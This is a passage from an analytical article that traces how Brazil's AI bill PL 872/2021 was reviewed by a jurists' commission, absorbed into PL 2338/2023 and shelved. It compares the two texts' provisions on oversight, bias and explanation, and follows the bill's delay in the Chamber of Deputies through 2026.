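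Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists the last panel's topics as risk grading, unacceptable risks and the precautionary principle, so the commission was considering a risk-based law several months before it finished its draft.

Some of the pressure for such a law came from industry. P&D Brasil, an association of Brazilian technology manufacturers, sent its lawyer Gustavo Xavier de Camargo to the hearing. He compared a driverless vehicle that sows seeds on a farm with one that carries people through city streets. The two may use similar technology but pose different dangers, so he wanted the law to judge risk by a system's specific purpose.

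Camargo applied the same idea to liability. He cited a 2020 European Parliament resolution that, he said, applied fault-based liability to low-risk AI. He noted that a single product may contain dozens of AI systems from different suppliers, and he didn't want a small start-up to be liable for a failure in another supplier's system. He also asked for clear penalties and wanted the law itself to define how supervision would work, with any central body coordinating the sector regulators. An industry group was asking for much of what Veneziano had left out, presumably because its members preferred known obligations to uncertain ones.

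The commission also accepted written comments. Sarlet and colleagues wrote on behalf of an AI ethics society and two graduate programmes at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul. They compared the three bills article by article and used the Chamber's bill as their base because it was the most complete.

They criticised all three bills for covering too little of an AI system's life cycle. Veneziano's Art. 1 mentions only the *use* of AI, but harm can begin earlier, when developers collect data or train and test a model. This criticism of the drafting was fair, although Art. 4 covers some design choices by requiring traceable decisions and tools for intervention. They also thought companies needed two years to adapt, whereas PL 872/2021 gave them no time.

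On other points they viewed the bill more favorably than the speakers of 2021 had. They recommended adding its foundations of diversity, transparency, reliability and human intervention to the Chamber's text. Gomes classed the bill as principles-based, but they said it proposed no principles, because they treated Art. 4 as a set of express, practical rules. They wanted those rules in the final law as well. They also praised the bill as the only one with prohibitions, but this praise is less deserved because the prohibitions came from Weverton's amendment.

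The lawyer Rafael De Conti sent a far more radical proposal in response to the commission's call for comments on three short bills of principles. He wanted to treat each AI system as a legal person, and his rewriting of Valentim's bill assigned 20% of what a system produced, after tax, to a public basic income fund. The share would rise to 35% after seven years and 50% after fourteen.

### A new text and the industry's reply

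The commission's final report was added to the official files of the three bills on 8 December 2022. It takes up more than 900 pages of the Senate's journal. The report proposed a draft law that sorted AI systems by risk, and Pacheco filed the draft as PL 2338/2023 the following year.

The old bills would have been hard to merge. Sarlet and colleagues had pointed out that Valentim's liability rule conflicted with the Chamber's. They also noted that the Chamber's bill called for risk-based management but defined no risk levels, so judges would have had to work them out. PL 872/2021 could not fill that gap. A combined text would have been longer than any of the three bills and would still have lacked the parts that speakers had asked for since July 2021.

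On 13 February 2023, Abes and another organisation, MCB, asked the Senate not to vote on the commission's report before a broad public consultation, according to the Senate's list of documents. Abes also sent the business sector's position on the report that day, and sent detailed comments on 23 March.

Spíndola had suggested a substitute with broad public participation in 2021, and the commission had since held hearings and taken written comments, but it did so before the draft existed. In April 2022 a company could say that it favoured risk-based rules without knowing which of its products the jurists would consider high-risk, so Abes had a reasonable case for another round of consultation.

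The Senate's list contains no written reply from the commission, but the temporary AI committee held a hearing on the report on 17 October 2023. The speakers were Mendes, Mota Alves, Bioni and two other former members of the commission. The Senate had not voted on the draft by then. The committee later held more hearings, and Abes had a seat at one of them.

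## How the bill was absorbed into PL 2338/2023

Pacheco made some changes to the jurists' draft and filed it as a new bill, PL 2338/2023. He could have offered the draft as a substitute for one of the three older bills instead.

A substitute keeps the number and author of the bill it replaces. If the Senate had adopted the jurists' text as a substitute for PL 872/2021, Brazil's AI framework would have carried Veneziano's name, even with none of his six articles left. If it had used PL 21/2020, a Chamber bill, the Chamber would have decided whether to accept the Senate's changes. Introducing a new Senate bill kept the final decision with the Senate.

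### From six bills to one

PL 872/2021 had no rapporteur when Pacheco filed his bill. Gomes had held the post since May 2021 but lost it on 21 December 2022, at the end of the legislature, according to the Senado Federal's record. The bill carried over into the next legislature.

The Senate created the temporary AI committee on 15 August 2023. The next day, it joined six bills and sent them to the committee: the three that the jurists had examined, along with PL 2338/2023, Valentim's PL 5691/2019 and a bill by Rodrigo Cunha on the use of AI to recreate the images and voices of dead people. The committee's chair, Carlos Viana, made Gomes rapporteur on 17 August. Apart from a gap of almost eight months, Gomes was in charge of Veneziano's bill from its first appearance on the Senate's agenda until the Senate archived it.

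The committee held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023. The speakers included Dora Kaufman and Loren Spíndola, who had both criticised PL 872/2021 two years earlier. Four more bills joined the group on 21 February 2024, bringing it to ten bills. The committee held four more hearings in July and September 2024, and this time a lawyer for CUT, a trade union federation, took part. None of the fourteen hearings was about Veneziano's bill.

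Gomes delivered his first report on 7 June 2024, and the committee took six months to approve it. It cancelled one meeting, gave members more time to study the text and then postponed the decision again in July. The number of amendments to PL 2338/2023 rose from six to 198. Gomes revised his report on 18 June, 4 July, 28 November, 3 December and 5 December, and in every version he recommended shelving PL 872/2021. By the end he had accepted 27 amendments in full and more than 50 in part.

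The committee approved the substitute on 5 December after the parties reached an agreement, Brasil de Fato reported. The full Senate considered it five days later under an urgent procedure. Gomes recommended rejecting every floor amendment still pending, including Amendment 243, which Veneziano had signed. The parties withdrew their requests for separate votes.

The Senate then approved the text in a symbolic vote, which did not formally record how each senator voted (Congresso em Foco). Four senators had their opposition noted, according to Senado Federal's history of PL 2338/2023: Cleitinho, Hamilton Mourão, Magno Malta and Eduardo Girão, who had chaired the 2021 debate on Veneziano's bill. PL 872/2021 reached the archive at 9:52 that evening.

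### Gomes's reasons

Gomes says little about PL 872/2021 in his June 2024 opinion, which the Federal Senate printed with the committee's agenda. He summarises the bill in three sentences and does not criticise it. He calls all the bills before him positive initiatives.

Gomes shelved PL 872/2021 because he considered PL 2338/2023 the most comprehensive bill. Pacheco's PL 2338/2023 had 45 articles, with both general principles and specific rules, while PL 872/2021 and four others consisted essentially of principles. Gomes wrote that PL 2338/2023 already covered those five in general terms, though some of its choices differed.

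Building on the broadest text is a reasonable way to handle ten overlapping bills, but "covered" is a generous description. Gomes bases it on the bills' shared aims, which were to make AI transparent, safe, reliable, ethical and free of discriminatory bias, and to ensure that it respects human rights and democratic values. By that standard almost any AI bill covers any other, and he does not show where each of Veneziano's articles ended up.

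Gomes was more careful with the 17 amendments that senators had proposed to PL 872/2021 in 2021. He says his substitute reflects twelve of them at least in part and that he rejected one, Valentim's. He does not mention the other four. One of the twelve, proposed by Senator Paulo Paim, would have required an employment study before AI could be used in public or consumer services. Gomes kept what he calls its "logic" in a new section on protecting workers, under which employers would have to reduce the harm to jobs but would not have to prove in advance that society would benefit.

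Another two of the twelve amendments would have deleted Veneziano's guideline on the gradual adoption of AI. Gomes's opinion thus contains clearer evidence that some of the amendments had influence than that the bill itself did.

### What survived

The table compares Veneziano's text with the substitute in Gomes's June opinion. The Senate approved a later version in December, so the June wording may not match the approved text exactly. The approved bill kept the substitute's main structure. It sorts AI systems by level of risk, sets different rules for each level, and creates a national system for regulation and governance, the SIA.

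| PL 872/2021 | Closest provisions in June 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention whenever necessary (Art. 2); tools for it in every system (Art. 4) | Oversight in proportion to risk; a right to human intervention or review of important decisions; supervisors able to override or stop high-risk systems | Became an enforceable duty, strictest for high-risk systems |
| Decisions without discriminatory or prejudiced bias (Art. 4) | A right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination and to have bias corrected, at every level of risk | Became an individual right, with a definition |
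| Traceable decisions (Art. 4) | Systems that can be audited; a right to an explanation of important decisions | Became a right to an explanation, with limits |
| Governance standards for continuous risk management (Art. 4) | Risk classification, impact assessments and reports of serious incidents | Became a set of specific duties |
| Democratic scrutiny, with debate and control by the population (Art. 4) | Participatory governance as a principle; a public database of AI systems | Mostly vanished |
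| Respect for autonomy (Art. 4) | Self-determination and freedom of choice as a principle | Survived as a principle |
| Respect for diversity (Arts. 2 and 4) and for lifestyle choices (Art. 4) | Plurality and diversity as a foundation; free development of the personality | Survived as general values |
| Solidarity between peoples and generations (Art. 4) | Nothing in the foundations or principles | Vanished |

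Gomes's draft ties human oversight to risk, a change that largely addresses Spíndola's objection from 2021. The people supervising a high-risk system must be able to ignore its output, reverse it or switch the system off. They must also know about people's tendency to trust machines too much.

However, the draft exempts a company from providing human review if it can prove that this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The company must then find another effective way to reconsider the decision. Veneziano's bill had no such exception, but it also gave no one the right to ask for a review.

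Gomes replaced a discrimination requirement that no developer could fully meet with one closer to ordinary law. The June text forbids "unlawful or abusive" discrimination and defines it by purpose or effect, so a company can break the rule without meaning to. The listed characteristics include race, gender, age, geographic origin and socioeconomic class. People affected by a system also gain a right to have bias corrected, which implies that some bias will get through.

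Traceability changed more in the June draft, which requires due diligence and auditability throughout a system's life cycle and gives affected people a right to an explanation. For someone without technical training, an explanation is more useful than traceability alone, which can mean a log that only the company's engineers read. But the company may still protect its trade secrets, and the right applies only to high-risk systems and those with "relevant legal effects".

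Risk management grew from one line into much of the bill. Gomes kept the preliminary assessment, in which a company classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and described it as a requirement. The requirement seems to have become weaker later, since Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, argued that the assessment in Art. 12 should be compulsory. It would hardly have needed to argue this if the Senate's text had already made it so. The coalition says a compulsory assessment would not hold back innovation, because the law would not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. That is persuasive for research, but small companies would still have to pay for the assessment when they launch a product. The coalition accepts that they might need lighter requirements.

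Little is left of democratic scrutiny. A public database lets journalists and researchers see which systems exist, but that is much less than "control by the population".

The biggest change across all these rows is in who must meet the requirements. Veneziano placed them on AI "solutions", whereas Gomes placed duties on developers, suppliers and the organisations that use a system, and defined each of these roles. Gomes also kept a supervisory authority and administrative penalties from Pacheco's bill to enforce the duties.

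### Similar words and common sources

The two texts could resemble each other even if Gomes and the jurists took nothing from Veneziano, because the same ideas were available to all of them elsewhere. The first principle in Gomes's draft is inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, which is also the title of the OECD's first principle. Veneziano's Art. 3 mentions inclusive growth and sustainable development too. He and the later drafters could each have taken the phrase from the OECD.

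A letter in the Senado Federal's files also offered the jurists the Portuguese version of a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. All 193 member states, including Brazil, had approved the recommendation.

Veneziano may have taken some of the Montreal Declaration's language from PL 5691/2019, which Valentim had filed two years earlier, rather than directly from the Declaration. Gomes notes that Art. 4 of PL 872/2021 has a similar structure to Art. 4 of Valentim's bill. Both articles include respect for people's autonomy, openness to democratic scrutiny and compatibility with social and cultural diversity. Since the committee was considering both bills, a phrase from Art. 4 in the final text could have come from either.

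An oddity shared by both texts would be better evidence, because two drafters are unlikely to introduce the same one independently. PL 872/2021 refers to solidarity between "peoples", where the Montreal Declaration has "people", but the phrase does not appear among the foundations or principles in Gomes's draft. Its absence doesn't rule out influence, since a competent drafter would have removed it anyway, but the main evidence that PL 2338/2023 absorbed Veneziano's text is still Gomes's word.

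The documents do support a more modest claim, that PL 872/2021 helped start the process, whatever happened to its wording. It was one of the three bills that the Senate gave the jurists as their starting point, and in 2024 Gomes was still responding to amendments from its 2021 debate.

### The refused loan under the new text

The woman whose bank refused her a loan would have been much better protected under Gomes's June draft than under PL 872/2021. The bank would have had to tell her beforehand that she was dealing with an AI system. After the refusal, she could have asked for an explanation of the data the system used and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion in her case. The bank would have had to provide this explanation free of charge, in plain language and within a reasonable time. She could then have contested the decision and asked for a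 person to review it.

If the explanation showed that her postcode had counted against her, she could argue indirect discrimination, which the draft defines as a seemingly neutral criterion that puts a person or group at a disadvantage. The bank would reply that postcodes help to predict who repays. The definition would give a court little help in judging that reply, because it makes an exception for criteria that are not "abusive and unlawful", and the two sides would be disputing whether the postcode is.

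She would no longer need to worry about whether a statistical credit model counts as AI, since the draft's definition covers systems that infer predictions or decisions from data. The bank could not easily avoid responsibility by blaming the company that built the model, because an organisation that uses a system has its own duties. She would rely on the Civil Code and the consumer code for compensation, as Gomes decided not to write special liability rules for AI. She could also complain to a regulator, presumably the Central Bank, within the new supervisory system.

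Most of this depends on how the law classifies credit scoring. Viana, the committee's chair, had proposed removing it from the list of high-risk systems. Gomes refused in June, writing that such systems undeniably have significant consequences for the people they assess. But he revised his text five more times before the Senate voted, and the Chamber can change it again.

If credit scoring came off the high-risk list, she would have to show that the refusal had "relevant legal effects", meaning negative legal consequences that affect fundamental rights and freedoms. A refused loan might not qualify, since nobody has a right to a loan. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the version Pacheco filed, also extends the right to contest to decisions with a significant impact on a person's interests, which a refused loan clearly has. Without high-risk status, she would keep the rights to prior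 information and non-discrimination, but the new law would not guarantee her the full explanation she needs to prove her case, and neither would Veneziano's bill.

### Delay in the Chamber of Deputies

PL 2338/2023 is not yet law, so for now she has only the narrower rights in existing law. The data protection law lets her ask for a review of a fully automated credit decision and for information on the criteria behind it. The bill has been in the Chamber since March 2025, and its rapporteur there is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Veneziano's state of Paraíba. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026), and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate before going further (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

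Talking first makes sense, because the Chamber could otherwise spend months on a compromise that the Senate then undid.

In July the Chamber postponed the vote again, until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) described the result for companies as a regulatory vacuum, though not a complete one, because they had to adapt immediately to the Superior Electoral Court's strict rules on AI for the 2026 campaign. Those rules cover AI in campaigns and don't help people in other situations, such as someone refused a loan by a bank.

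The elections are over, but as of early December 2026 the Chamber does not appear to have voted on the bill. There is also no sign of agreed changes to the Senate's text.

FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, complained that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty, and called for clear rules that would promote innovation without weakening safety or fundamental rights. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, has sent recommendations for improving PL 2338/2023. It has also commented on PL 6237/2025, a newer AI governance bill under discussion alongside the Senate's text.

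If the Chamber amends PL 2338/2023, the Senate will have to vote on the changes. Veneziano, whose new term runs until 2035, would then have another chance to influence the bill that replaced his.
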